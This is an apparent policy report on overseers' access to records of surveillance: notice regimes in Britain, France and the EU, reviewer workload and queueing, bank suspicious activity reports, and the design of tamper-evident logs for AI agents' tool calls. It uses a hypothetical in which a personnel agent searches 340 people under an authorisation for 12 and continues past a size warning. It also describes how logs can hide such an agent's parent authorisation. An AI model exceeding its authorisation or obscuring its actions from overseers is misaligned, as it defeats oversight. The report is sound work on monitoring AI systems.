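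In an urgent case, officers can switch the system on first, but must ask for approval without undue delay and within 24 hours. Article 5 sets no deadline for the court's answer. If the court refuses, officers must stop immediately and delete the data and all the results. Lord Fox sought the same 24-hour limit for urgent authorisations under Part 7A, and the deletion rule is clearer than anything ministers offered him.

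The notice may contain very little. Article 5 leaves its timing and most of its contents to national law. The notice must at least include the information that the authorities need for their annual reports to the European Commission, chiefly the decisions on requests for approval and their outcome. It must leave out sensitive operational data, which the Act defines as police data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A data protection authority might therefore learn that a court had approved one use of facial recognition, but not whom the police were looking for. This exclusion makes sense during a live search, when a leak could warn the suspect. But Article 5 does not require the police to supply the missing details even after the danger has passed, when there is less reason to withhold them.

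A "use" is also a poor measure of scale. One afternoon at a railway station could produce one notice and tens of thousands of scanned faces. A court has to limit each approval to the time, area and people strictly necessary, so the best information about scale will be in the court's file. An authority that receives only the notice would have to use its other powers to see that file.

This report has no figures for how many notices authorities received in 2025 or 2026, and no account of what they did with any of them. The published text provides for annual reports from the authorities to the Commission, which must publish a summary. Until those figures appear, the law is an example of how to write a duty to notify, but it is not evidence of whether anyone reads the notices.

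### Notices about informants who commit crimes

British law also contains a duty similar to the one Lord West wanted. Since August 2021, police forces, intelligence services and some other bodies have been able to authorise an informant or undercover officer to take part in a crime, for example by handling drugs for a gang they have infiltrated. The agency makes the decision itself but must notify a judicial commissioner of each authorisation as soon as reasonably practicable and within seven days.

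Commissioners received notices covering 1,018 individuals in 2024, according to IPCO's report. The report gives the number of authorisations as 739 in its text and 658 in a table, and does not explain the difference. The table lists all 658 as considered by a judicial commissioner, and marks refusals as "n/a" because a commissioner has no power to refuse. The 13 commissioners each work 80 days a year and also handle warrants.

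When ministers opposed notices for datasets, the same commissioners were already receiving about two or three notices a working day about informants' crimes, which are far more dangerous. This shows that IPCO could cope with a few hundred notices a year. It does not prove that notices about datasets would have been worth the trouble, because a list of company directors cannot injure somebody the way an informant's crime can.

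### How the four regimes cope with volume

| | UK communications data | French surveillance requests | EU live facial recognition | UK informants' crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | An application, often for several items | A request to use a technique | Each use | Each authorisation |
| Main contents | Data, dates, necessity, proportionality | Technique, purpose, reasons, duration, targets | Approval decisions and outcomes, without sensitive operational data | Missing |
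| Deadline for sending | Before access, except in urgent cases | Before the prime minister decides | Left to national law | Seven days |
| Latest yearly volume | 329,098 (2024) | Over 73,000 (2018); later total missing | Missing | 658 or 739 (2024) |
| People | Missing | Nine members; staff missing | Missing | 13 part-time judges |
| Time to respond | Targets from six working hours to six working days | 24 or 72 hours | None for the notice | None |
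| What the recipient does | Approves, returns or rejects | Advises; the Conseil d'État can block | Reports to the Commission each year | Considers the case but cannot refuse |

The two large regimes depend on standard forms. If every application gives the dates, the type of data and the reasons in the same places, an official can find what is missing in minutes and tell the applicant what to correct. Standard forms also make recurring mistakes easier to see. IPCO tells the police why it returns applications, and can change what it asks for when the answers are inadequate.

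An agreement between Britain and the United States lets British agencies obtain messages directly from American companies. A normal interception warrant covers up to six months of future messages, but some American companies hand over messages going back several years. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office told MI5 that its staff were not thinking enough about this difference. MI5 offered to record the dates of each request internally for inspectors to examine later. The Commissioner refused to wait for an inspection and used his legal powers to require every authority to state the period in advance. Judicial commissioners reviewed 3,265 statements under these arrangements in 2024.

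As with Lord West's notices, the question was whether the information could wait for an inspection. To supply it sooner, the agencies had to add one line to a form. That line was valuable because a judge would read it before deciding whether the request was proportionate.

The small regimes need no such machinery as long as their powers are rarely used, because an overseer can read every notice carefully. Few police forces will have grounds to search for a kidnapper with live facial recognition, and few informants need permission to commit a crime. If cities began to use live facial recognition every day, the recipients of the AI Act's notices would get many short messages without the most useful details, and they would need a better form as well as more staff.

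None of these laws can guarantee that the overseer receives every case, because the agency first has to recognise that it has one. During an inspection in 2023, IPCO found that MI5 had arranged for companies to supply data voluntarily, and it later emerged that GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, read the rules in the same way. Under the code of practice then in force, authorities were not to invite phone and internet companies to disclose communications data like this. The agencies argued that the public could expect such sharing because the relevant powers were in published Acts. The Commissioner called this argument wholly unrealistic and ruled that the agencies had made an error, but he accepted that the rule was hard to follow in practice. The Government removed the rule from the code that came into force in June 2025.

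Even the definition of communications data is uncertain. IPCO and the Home Office have disagreed about electronic payment records, which can fall within it, and IPCO wants Parliament to clarify the law. An investigator who thinks a payment record is ordinary financial data will not send an application, and the office's totals will not show the omission.

Companies outside the investigating agency hold communications data, so they can check requests before releasing it. In 2024 a telecommunications company refused a request for data and told IPCO that officers had made it without an approved application. The company had no interest in the investigation and could compare the request with the paperwork. No outside company makes that comparison when an agency searches its own databases, though the agency can build the check into its software.

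### Whether quick approval means thin scrutiny

Anyone who suspects that IPCO approves applications automatically can begin with its rejections. They fell sharply while the number of decisions rose.

| Decisions on communications data | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 199,482 | 291,345 |
| Returned for rework | 23,596 | 29,129 |
| Rejected | 244 | 65 |
| Total | 223,322 | 320,539 |

In 2020 officials rejected about one application in 915, and in 2024 about one in 4,900. The workload had grown, the pay budget had not changed since 2017, and the most urgent applicants expected an answer the same day. about:intel argues more broadly that the amount of data, and the technology agencies use to interpret it, overwhelm effective oversight. An official with a long queue would find it easier to approve a fluent application than to challenge it.

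In its defence, IPCO says officials return a bad application far more often than they reject it. They returned 9% of the applications they decided in 2024, which IPCO presents as an illustration of the scrutiny it gives every case. The most common reason was that the applicant had not shown the data to be necessary. Officials recorded this reason 8,320 times, nearly twice as often as in 2023, though part of the rise may be due to better record-keeping, since IPCO had refined how its system records reasons. Officials also recorded clerical errors, including 4,704 cases in which the applicant had wrongly ticked a box or failed to tick one.

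Warrants are a useful comparison because judges decide them, usually after a minister or senior officer has approved the application. Judicial commissioners considered 3,059 warrants for targeted interception in 2024 and refused one. Across all the powers for which the report counts decisions, they refused 13 of about 7,200 applications and asked for more information in 93 cases, or a little over 1%. If a low refusal rate proved that scrutiny was thin, the judges' scrutiny would be thin too. Officials who deal with communications data send applications back far more often, but their applications come from a much wider range of people, many of whom have less legal help.

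The return rate is therefore better evidence than the rejection rate, but the totals do not show how many of the 29,129 applications the police resubmitted, or whether they had narrowed the request or merely improved the wording. An official who gets a detective to request a month of someone's call records instead of a year has protected that person's privacy. But if the detective makes the same request with a longer explanation of why it is necessary, the official may only have taught her how to write applications. Comparing the first and second versions of a sample of returned cases would settle this with fairly little work.

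Careful reading of requests would still miss some mistakes. In one case that IPCO investigated, a suicidal person called the emergency number and the call ended before the police knew where they were. Someone wrote down one digit of the phone number incorrectly, and officers went to a stranger's home. The request was well justified, but nothing in the reasons given for it could have revealed the wrong digit. Approval also does nothing to keep data safe after it is obtained. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that GCHQ has lost track of thousands of memory sticks, discs and other devices, some of which may hold material obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act.

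Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, took a more favourable view of the British arrangements, describing the office's work as essential and its oversight as integral to the Act. Sir Brian Leveson, the Commissioner, wrote in his annual report that overseers abroad hold up the British system as a benchmark. Both men have good reason to know how the system operates, but both also have an interest in its reputation, and neither said in these statements how long an official spends on an application.

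The French evidence is harder to judge because the number of unfavourable opinions is missing. The commission answers within one day or three, often through a single member, which leaves little time to re-examine a request. Its president, Mazauric, told the Assemblée nationale before his appointment that its opinions are credible because the members are independent and decide as a group. This is a good argument for cases that reach a panel, but it is weaker when one member decides alone. The CNCTR's *Annual Report* (2025) found that the services' activity had remained under control in 2024, even though they used the most intrusive techniques more often.

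Unfavourable opinions became less common that year, which the CNCTR attributed to better dialogue with the services. The services may have learned to drop weak requests before submitting them, in which case the commission was preventing intrusion without having to reject those requests. Alternatively, the commission may have grown used to the services' way of thinking. Either explanation would fit the fall, but a count of the requests that services withdrew or narrowed after talking to the commission would help to distinguish them.

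## How many notices an overseer can review

Storing a notice costs almost nothing. If each record takes up a kilobyte, a million records a day fill about 365 gigabytes in a year, which fits on a cheap home computer disk. The main constraint is reading time, because a person needs minutes for each record. The total reading time determines whether an overseer needs part of one official's time or several thousand staff.

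### Minutes per notice

Suppose an overseer receives a million events a day and wants someone to spend two minutes on each. An official who reads for six hours a day gets through 180 events, so the overseer would need about 5,560 reviewers. Now suppose it instead receives 300 notices a year about new datasets, which is more than the British services' 177 warrants in 2021 would suggest. One person spending half an hour on each notice could read them all in 25 six-hour days.

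The hypothetical fraud unit falls between these cases. Its 20 analysts run 200 queries a day in total, slightly more than one reviewer can read. If AI agents did the same work with 7,200 tool calls a day, the overseer would need 40 reviewers.

The estimate of two minutes per notice is a guess. A reviewer might need only seconds to confirm that a query matches the case number beside it, but far longer to decide whether the search was necessary. Anyone designing such a scheme should start by timing people as they read a few hundred real notices. If the average is six minutes, the overseer would need three times as many staff.

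### Why an office needs spare capacity

An office with just enough reviewers for an average day will still fall behind, because notices don't arrive evenly. The simplest formula in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from a notice's arrival to the end of its review:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of notices the office can finish in a day, and arrivals are the average number that come in. Multiplying the average time by the arrivals gives the average number of notices in the office. For an office that can review 100 a day, the results are:

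| Arrivals a day | Average time in the system | Average number in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| Over 100 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If an office can review 100 notices a day, an increase in arrivals from 95 to 99 a day makes it about 4% busier, but a notice takes five times as long to get through. If 110 arrive each day, the backlog grows by ten a day. After 250 working days, the office has 2,500 unread notices, and a new one has to wait five weeks.

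The formula assumes that notices arrive independently and at random around a steady average. It also assumes that one reviewer, or a team working as one, takes them in order, that most reviews are short and a few are long, and that the office has been running long enough for average delays to stabilize. Real notices come in bursts. A large police operation can cause one, and an AI agent can generate a day's worth of notices in a minute. Bursts usually make delays longer than the formula predicts, so an overseer that must respond within a day should plan for far fewer notices than it could theoretically handle, even though a finance ministry may see the spare capacity as idle staff.

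### A good detector and a thousand false alarms

Software can select the notices that people read, but most of those it selects may be false alarms if improper access is rare. Suppose that 10 of the day's million events are improper, and that a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 10 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the alerts would be real.

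This is still a great improvement, since only one in 100,000 of all events was improper. But an alert takes longer to handle than a routine notice, because someone has to find out what happened. At 20 minutes each, the alerts would occupy 56 reviewers.

If the overseer has only six reviewers, they can investigate 108 alerts a day. If they chose these at random from the 1,010, they would find about one real case. Suppose the overseer makes the detector stricter, so that it catches only 80% of the improper events but wrongly flags just 0.01% of the others. It would then raise about 108 alerts, including eight real cases. The six reviewers would find more improper events, even though the detector misses more, because they could investigate every alert.

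### What banks send to the authorities

Banks have sent reports on this scale for years. In many countries, a bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must report the suspicion to a financial intelligence unit, a state office that analyses the reports and passes some on to investigators. These reports are called suspicious transaction reports or, in Britain and the United States, suspicious activity reports. American institutions must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious.

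FinCEN, a US Treasury bureau, collected 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Spending ten minutes reading each suspicious activity report would occupy about 600 people all year. Britain received 866,616 such reports in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*.

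Report volumes can rise much faster than staff numbers. German institutions filed 374,693 reports in 2025, 41% more than the year before (Boffa, 2026, *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*). Yet the number of analysis reports that Germany's financial intelligence unit (FIU) sent to other authorities fell by 24% to 67,024. The unit attributes this to concentrating on riskier and more complex cases, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*. That may be sensible, but the totals don't show whether it chose the right cases. In Lithuania, the financial crime service, FCIS, received about 102,000 reports in 2025 and assigned 21,295 to analysts for closer study. The head of its money-laundering board attributed much of the growth in reports to better technology at financial firms, including automated monitoring and AI. Such automation can increase the number of reports without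 helping the recipient's analysts read them faster.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed in the United States from 2014 to 2023. Access is only a rough measure of use, because officials can download 5,000 reports at once without reading them, or read a report's main details on a search screen without opening it. Most cash reports describe lawful business, so the figure can't be applied to reports of suspicious activity.

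Reports cost money to produce even if nobody opens them. GAO calculated from FinCEN's estimates that a cash report costs the sender about $3.40. Some banks and credit unions estimate the cost at between $10 and $81, because staff check reports before filing them. At those rates, the 21.5 million cash reports filed in 2025 cost between about $73 million and $1.7 billion.

### Crying wolf

Banks have good reason to report too much. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models how excessive reporting can leave investigators with less information. An earlier draft (Takáts, 2006) sets out the mathematics. In the model, a bank examines a transfer and gets imperfect evidence of whether it is criminal. It can then file a short report that cannot convey everything it knows. The government fines the bank if investigators later prove that an unreported transfer was money laundering, but never for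 reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose one transfer in ten is money laundering and the bank judges correctly 90% of the time whether a transfer is criminal. Half of the transfers it finds suspicious are then criminal, compared with about 1.2% of the rest. As long as the bank reports only the suspicious ones, investigators can focus on the transfers most likely to be criminal.

Suppose also that investigators would uncover one in ten of the unreported crimes, and that a report costs the bank £50. If the bank doesn't report an innocent-looking transfer, the risk of a fine is about 0.12%. If the fine is more than about £41,000, the bank saves money by reporting that transfer too. It then reports everything, and investigators learn nothing from the reports because they no longer separate suspicious transfers from the rest. In Takáts's model, moderate fines increase prosecutions, but very high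 fines reduce them to the same level as no fines, while the bank still pays for all the monitoring and paperwork.

Takáts found that American data fitted this account. Fines and reports rose steeply in the years to 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. Prosecutors' priorities may also have changed, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that reporting had increased and the quality of information had fallen in most countries, but the Netherlands had avoided this problem.

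Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts, whose model also predicts that some pressure improves reporting. It also shows that a rise in the number of reports doesn't by itself prove that banks are reporting defensively.

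The model applies when the sender decides what is suspicious. A duty to notify an overseer of every dataset or query leaves the sender no such decision, so it resembles the American rule on cash. The overseer would get many routine records because the rule requires them, not because the sender feared leaving something out. Unlike a bank, which reports on its customers, an agency that notifies an overseer reports on itself. An agency with something to hide has little reason to limit the number of notices, since it would benefit if the overseer were too busy to find it.

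### Searching the unread reports later

A report that nobody reads on arrival can still be useful years later. Authorised agencies searched FinCEN's stored reports more than 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. Criminal investigators at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched them in 94% of their cases. Reports prompted only 11.7% of the investigations the IRS investigators opened, but the main subject appeared in at least one report in 88.6% of them.

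The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting laws, cites the 11.7% as evidence that the reports are becoming less valuable. That figure leaves out cases in which a stored report helped an investigation that had begun for another reason. But a filing about a suspect did not necessarily help to catch them. In a GAO survey, an estimated 90% of law enforcement agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead of the cash reports, though some of them less efficiently. The British evidence comes closer to measuring results. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* estimates that suspicious activity reports helped the authorities deny criminals £230.4 million in the year to March 2023, 36% of the total value denied.

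An overseer could use old notices in the same way. If a journalist complained that the police had been examining her phone records, staff could search three years of notices for her name in seconds, provided the notices contained names. But tax investigators usually start with a suspect, while an overseer often has no name to search for, because people rarely know that an agency has searched their data improperly and so don't complain.

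The stored notices would themselves be a danger. Two representatives of think tanks and privacy groups told GAO that collecting information on lawful cash transactions could create a vast database for surveillance. A searchable list of everyone an intelligence service had looked up would be much more sensitive.

### Grouping notices and setting thresholds

Grouping events reduces the number of notices without leaving any event out. The 374,693 German reports covered 3.2 million transactions, or between eight and nine each on average. An agency could likewise send one notice for all the queries in an investigation. But a reviewer could then miss one improper search among 200 proper ones.

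Grouping many people in one report can make it harder to use, as American cash reports show. In fiscal year 2023, law enforcement agencies accessed 52% of the stored reports that named more than 50 parties, but 2.3% of those that named one to five. The longer reports came up more often because they contained more names to match, and some officials complained that they were hard to interpret and produced false matches. Some agencies found large groups of unrelated people unhelpful, and banks found the rules for combining transactions unclear. An overseer that allows grouping should therefore write its own rule for it and require each notice to state how many people and records it covers.

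A threshold removes small cases. The $10,000 threshold for American cash reports dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if adjusted for inflation. GAO calculated that even a $20,000 threshold would have cut that year's filings by 65%. Most law enforcement agencies opposed raising the threshold. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that nearly half of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025 had a main subject with a cash report below $20,000. The higher threshold would have eliminated those reports, though some of the investigations would surely have gone ahead without them.

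People also learn to stay below a threshold. American institutions reported more than 900,000 instances a year of customers apparently splitting up transactions to do so. If an agency had to notify its overseer only of searches that returned more than 1,000 records, an analyst could run two smaller searches instead.

A British threshold seems to have done less damage. A firm that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against prosecution before it goes ahead. The agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* says that a higher threshold introduced in 2023 led to fewer requests, with no marked effect on the value of assets denied to criminals. The number of refusals rose. IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) gives the new threshold as £1,000 and the latest total as 57,666 requests. The Paypers reported a peak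 of about 105,000. The threshold may not explain all of the improvement, because the agency had also doubled its number of intelligence officers, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025).

The British threshold is fairly safe because a small sum of money usually means a small loss. The number of records is a much poorer guide to intrusion on privacy, because a search for a journalist's source may return only one record.

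### Summaries, deadlines and money

An overseer could instead receive a short summary of each notice while the agency keeps the full record. A reviewer who spent 15 seconds on each of 200 summaries would finish in 50 minutes and have time to read 15 full records at 20 minutes each. But the agency would write the summaries, and Takáts's point about short reports applies to them. A reviewer would have no reason to request the full record behind a bland or misleading summary. The agency would also have to preserve every record unchanged until the overseer had a fair chance to request it.

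Deadlines can give the riskiest notices priority. Suppose the office that can review 100 notices a day receives 99, of which 20 are urgent, and its reviewers drop everything else when an urgent one arrives. Under the same assumptions as before, an urgent notice takes less than five minutes instead of a full six-hour day. The other notices take 1.25 days, which is only an hour and a half longer than without the priority rule.

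Sorting notices by risk is worthwhile while the office can keep up. When it can't, low-risk notices pile up, and managers may miss the backlog because urgent work is still on time. The law firm Freshfields reports that the head of Germany's financial intelligence unit credited sorting by risk and an AI system with clearing its backlog. PwC consultants, however, found that a backlog had gone undetected because the unit lacked internal controls, and that about 100,000 reports from January 2020 to September 2022 were unprocessed. An overseer that sorts by risk should publish the age of its oldest unread notice along with its average response time.

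Who judges the risk also matters. Under the Dutch system, described in FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual report 2025* (2026), companies report unusual transactions, including any that exceed certain fixed values. The intelligence unit analyses these transactions and passes only those it judges suspicious to investigators. Companies therefore don't make the final judgement, and investigators have much less to read, but the unit needs enough analysts to review the reports.

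Takáts proposed charging banks a fee for each report, because each extra report makes the others less informative. A fee for each access notice would work badly, because an agency could save money by signing one broad authorisation instead of ten narrow ones, which would be worse for privacy. A fee based on the number of people affected would avoid this, but agencies and overseers would have to agree on how to count them.

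Tying the overseer's staffing to its workload would be more useful. The Paypers reports that a levy on British industry has paid for nearly 400 staff to work on economic crime. A law on access notices could require one reviewer for every 150 notices a day, which would leave a sixth of each reviewer's time spare at two minutes per notice. Ministers could not cut the overseer's budget while its caseload grew, as happened to IPCO. But the overseer would gain staff as notices increased, so it would have little reason to ask for fewer notices.

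## How AI systems' logs can reach an outside body

A reviewer can judge a search in two minutes only if the record shows what the system did and on whose authority. AI agents make such records harder to keep because one agent can hand work to another, which may run on a different organisation's computers. The overseer also needs a way to obtain the records and a reason to believe that nobody has altered them.

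### What a record of one tool call should contain

Suppose the tax office suspects that one of its staff has warned a trader about a fraud investigation. A senior official signs authorisation 2291, which lets an investigator examine the job histories and declared outside interests of the 12 people who worked on the trader's file. The investigator gives the job to an AI case agent. The case agent can't access the personnel database, so it requests their records from a second agent, run by the personnel department. The second agent mistakenly searches for the whole enforcement division, and the database returns the details of 340 people.

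A useful record of that search would contain these fields:

| Field | Entry in this example | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October, 10:42:07 | Whether the authorisation was in force |
| System and version | Personnel agent 3.2, with the version of its AI model | Whether the same fault could affect other searches |
| User or parent agent | Case agent, step 17, for investigator 0416 | Who started the work |
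| Authorisation relied on | 2291 | Who allowed it, and for what purpose |
| Tool | Personnel database, search only | Whether the agent could change data |
| Arguments | Division: enforcement; job history and outside interests | Whether the search matched the authorisation |
| Data touched | 340 people, two fields each | How many people it affected |
| Result | 340 rows sent to the case agent | Where the data went next |
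| Block or override | Size warning at 50 people; the agent continued | Whether a safeguard worked |

An overseer with a copy of authorisation 2291 could spot the mistake from this record alone, because the authorisation covers 12 people and the search returned 340.

Now suppose the personnel agent doesn't record the parent agent. It works under its own account and has standing permission to answer managers' questions about staff, so it enters that permission in the authorisation field. The record then describes a routine, validly authorised search by a system that makes thousands of them, and nothing in it connects the search to 2291. The case agent's log is little help, because it contains only a question to another agent and the answer.

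If the personnel agent receives 40 requests a minute and the two clocks may differ by three seconds in either direction, an overseer who tries to match the two logs by time will find about four requests that fit. A missing authorisation number would matter less if the parent was recorded, because the overseer could find the number at step 17 of the case agent's log.

Software engineers already find faults with tools that follow a job across many machines. Under a web standard called Trace Context, each request carries one identifier for the whole job and another for the step that sent it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has drafted common names for agents, AI models and tool calls. In its 2025 drafts, recording a tool's arguments and results was optional, since they may contain personal data. The drafts had no standard field for a legal authorisation,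 though an agency could add one. Engineers also often keep only a sample of these records, which is enough to find a slow server, but an overseer would miss any data access outside the sample.

Faulty or malicious software could copy an authorisation number from another case, so an identifier does not prove that the case agent was entitled to use it. The personnel agent should therefore demand a digitally signed credential. OAuth, a widely used system for letting one program act on a person's behalf, has an extension in which the credential can name the person and the whole chain of programs acting for them. A database applying the extension bases its access decision on the person and the latest program, and treats the earlier programs as background information. An overseer needs to know about those earlier programs, so the agency would have to copy the whole chain into its log.

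Laws on logging tend to list the actions to be recorded. The ICO tells British law enforcement bodies to log the collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure of personal data. The personnel agent's search is a consultation, and sending the rows to another department may be a disclosure. A log could record both correctly and still leave out the case agent. Logs can also be too brief to use. Vieth and Wetzling cite an entry that reads only "file changed", without showing who changed the file, when or how.

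Dutch rules come closer to requiring a link between each use of data and the permission for it. *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, describes temporary rules that the Netherlands introduced in 2020 for bulk datasets. A minister assigns each dataset to one of three access regimes and must notify the CTIVD, the Dutch oversight body, of every decision. Under the strictest regime, permission to process the data lasts 12 months and must relate to a specific investigation. An overseer that already holds records of such permissions could use software to compare them with the authorisation field in every log entry.

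### Four ways to deliver the records

An agency can send the overseer a copy of each log entry as its system writes it, or export a file of entries every week or month. It can let the overseer log in and search the entries, or run searches for the overseer on request.

| Route | Delay | Main cost | Independence | Secrecy | Second store of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous copies | Seconds | A secure connection, and staff to maintain it | The agency can't alter an entry after sending it | The overseer can search in private | Large |
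| Periodic extracts | Days to months | Preparing and checking each file | The agency could alter entries before export | The overseer can search in private | Medium |
| Direct access | Minutes | Terminals and security-cleared staff | The overseer chooses what to read, on a system the agency runs | The agency may see what the overseer searches for | None, unless the overseer exports data |
| Queries on request | Days or weeks | The agency's staff time | The agency runs the search | The agency knows every question | Very small |

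If the logs were copied continuously, the overseer could learn about the 340 people while the case agent was still working. Storing full copies would cost little, but securing them would cost a good deal more because they would contain the job histories of everyone the agents looked up. If one overseer held copies from 30 agencies, a thief could steal them all in one break-in instead of 30.

Vieth and Wetzling report the objection that electronic access for overseers creates another target for spies and criminals. They answer that Dutch, Swiss and Norwegian experience shows that an overseer can protect its systems, and that overseers with the same level of protection as an intelligence service are no easier to hack. This is a fair answer to the charge that overseers are careless, but a second store of data gives attackers another target even if it is equally secure. Vieth and Wetzling also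 advise overseers to consider carefully which records they need to keep if the agency already has them.

Periodic extracts limit that risk if the overseer deletes each file after checking it. Vieth and Wetzling note that the agency cannot adjust an extract after handing it over, and that overseers can analyse it with software they choose, without disturbing a system the agency is using. But the agency can alter entries until the export date, and an overseer that receives files every month will usually be too late to stop anything.

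Direct access provides fresher and often more complete records, and lets inspectors react while an operation is still under way. In 2019 the British, Danish and Norwegian overseers used dedicated terminals on the intelligence services' premises, while the Swiss overseer could log in from its own office. British inspectors could also tell a service's staff to export data, for example as a spreadsheet, for study without affecting the original system. Some overseers have permanent access, and others must ask for it in each investigation. Even permanent access may be incomplete, because services can keep some of their internal restrictions in place.

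An overseer that must request access can lose it for non-technical reasons. One delegation that Interface surveyed could obtain copies of logs only for an oversight project that its institution had already approved. Since February 2025, the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has had too many vacant seats to form the quorum it needs to approve new projects. Agencies must still supply information for projects that the board approved earlier, but the vacancies may make new requests difficult.

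Vieth and Wetzling find duplication the most convincing objection. Agencies already check their own logs, with more experience and staff than an overseer has, so an overseer could waste its small budget repeating the work. Vieth and Wetzling think some repetition is worthwhile, because an overseer that only reviews the agency's own checks learns little about how the systems work. They also expect automatic logs to save agencies time, since staff would have fewer questions to answer, but they do not estimate how much.

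A combination of routes would suit AI agents best. The agency could continuously send a short version of each entry, with the time, the agents, the authorisation number, the tool and the number of people affected, but without names, arguments or results. It would keep the full entries on its own system, where inspectors could search them directly. In the example, the overseer would see within seconds that a search under authorisation 2291 had returned 340 people, but not their names. However, the agency would hold the only full copy and could edit it before an inspector looked.

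### Making alterations visible

A tamper-evident log solves that problem without giving the overseer the full entries. It uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If somebody changes "340" to "12" in the personnel record, the hash changes completely. Nobody has found a practical way to create two records with the same SHA-256 hash, so an overseer that holds only the hash can check later whether the agency has produced the original record.

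A hash can still leak information if the record is easy to guess. Someone with a staff list could hash every name on it and look for a match. To prevent this, the agency adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and stores the number with the record.

Separate hashes show whether somebody has changed a record, but an agency could still drop a record and its hash together. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one:

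new hash = H(previous hash, new record)

Here H is the hash function. Suppose the agency sends the latest hash to the overseer every hour. If an official deletes record 500 the following week, every later hash changes, and the recalculated chain no longer matches the hashes the overseer has kept. The official could still have changed the record undetected in the first hour, before the agency sent a hash that covered it. If the agency never sent any hashes, it could alter a record, recalculate the chain and present a consistent log.

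Chains are slow to check. To confirm that the first of a million records is in the chain, the overseer must work through all the later entries. A Merkle tree, invented by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, combines hashes in pairs instead. With eight records, the agency calculates a hash for each one. It then combines neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two, and then a single hash called the root, which it sends to the overseer.

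If the overseer later asks for record 3, the agency supplies the record and three hashes: h4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The overseer then takes these steps:

1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 and hash the pair, which gives the hash for records 3 and 4.
3. Combine that with the hash for records 1 and 2, which gives the hash for records 1 to 4.
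4. Combine that with the hash for records 5 to 8, and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, record 3 was in the log when the agency sent the root, and nobody has changed it since. Eight records need three supplied hashes because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Twenty doublings of a single record give 1,048,576, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A billion entries, roughly the number of agent decisions that Anthropic's software analysed in August 2026, would take 30 hashes.

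A similar proof shows that today's log begins with yesterday's log unchanged, so the agency has only added entries. Web browsers already rely on this method through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates used to verify websites' identities, so that a site's owner can notice a false one.

An agency could try to keep two versions of its log and send one root to the overseer and another to a court. The simplest defence is to publish the roots, which reveal nothing about the records. The agency can also delete a record when its retention period ends. It erases the record and its random number but leaves the hash, so the proofs for all the other records still work.

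However, a hash can't reveal an event that the system never logged. If someone switches off logging before the personnel search, the agency can still produce a valid Merkle tree of everything else. The tree also protects false entries as well as true ones. Emil Bock Greve, who ran the secretariat of Denmark's oversight board, told Vieth and Wetzling that overseers must therefore check the logging tools to make sure the logs are complete and correct.

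An inspector could check whether a log is complete by comparing it with a log from another system. If the database recorded 341 queries from the personnel agent and the agent's own log contains 340, one is missing. Interface reports that two delegations had seen cases where double logs became necessary, and that agencies had also felt the need for them. The inspector could also run a few test searches and see whether they appear in the logs. Neither check would catch someone who copied the whole database from a backup disk, because that person would not have sent a query.

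### Proving facts about secret orders

Sometimes the public, or another part of government, needs to know that officials are following the rules but isn't allowed to see any of the records. American courts have this problem with surveillance orders. Many cases are under seal, and gag orders prevent technology companies from telling their customers about the orders. One judge suggested releasing a few facts about each case on a paper cover sheet. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposed using cryptography instead.

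In this design, a judge would publish a commitment for each order, investigators would publish one for each request to a company, and the company would publish one for each reply. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, and one way to make one is to hash a record together with a random number. Other people can't read the contents, but whoever made the commitment can't later claim that it contained something else.

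A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The police could use one to prove that the account in their request was the account in the judge's order, and an observer could check the proof without learning whose account it was. Frankle and colleagues used a type of proof called a SNARK, which is short and quick to check. The courts can control how much each statement discloses by adjusting how specific it is.

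For statistics, the design uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing one another their figures. Suppose three courts have issued 12, 30 and 5 orders and want to publish only the total. Each court splits its number into three random-looking parts and gives one to each of three computers. The parts add up to the original number once everyone ignores the thousands:

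| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Sum, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | 415 | 283 | 314 | 12 |
| Court 2 | 901 | 77 | 52 | 30 |
| Court 3 | 640 | 118 | 247 | 5 |
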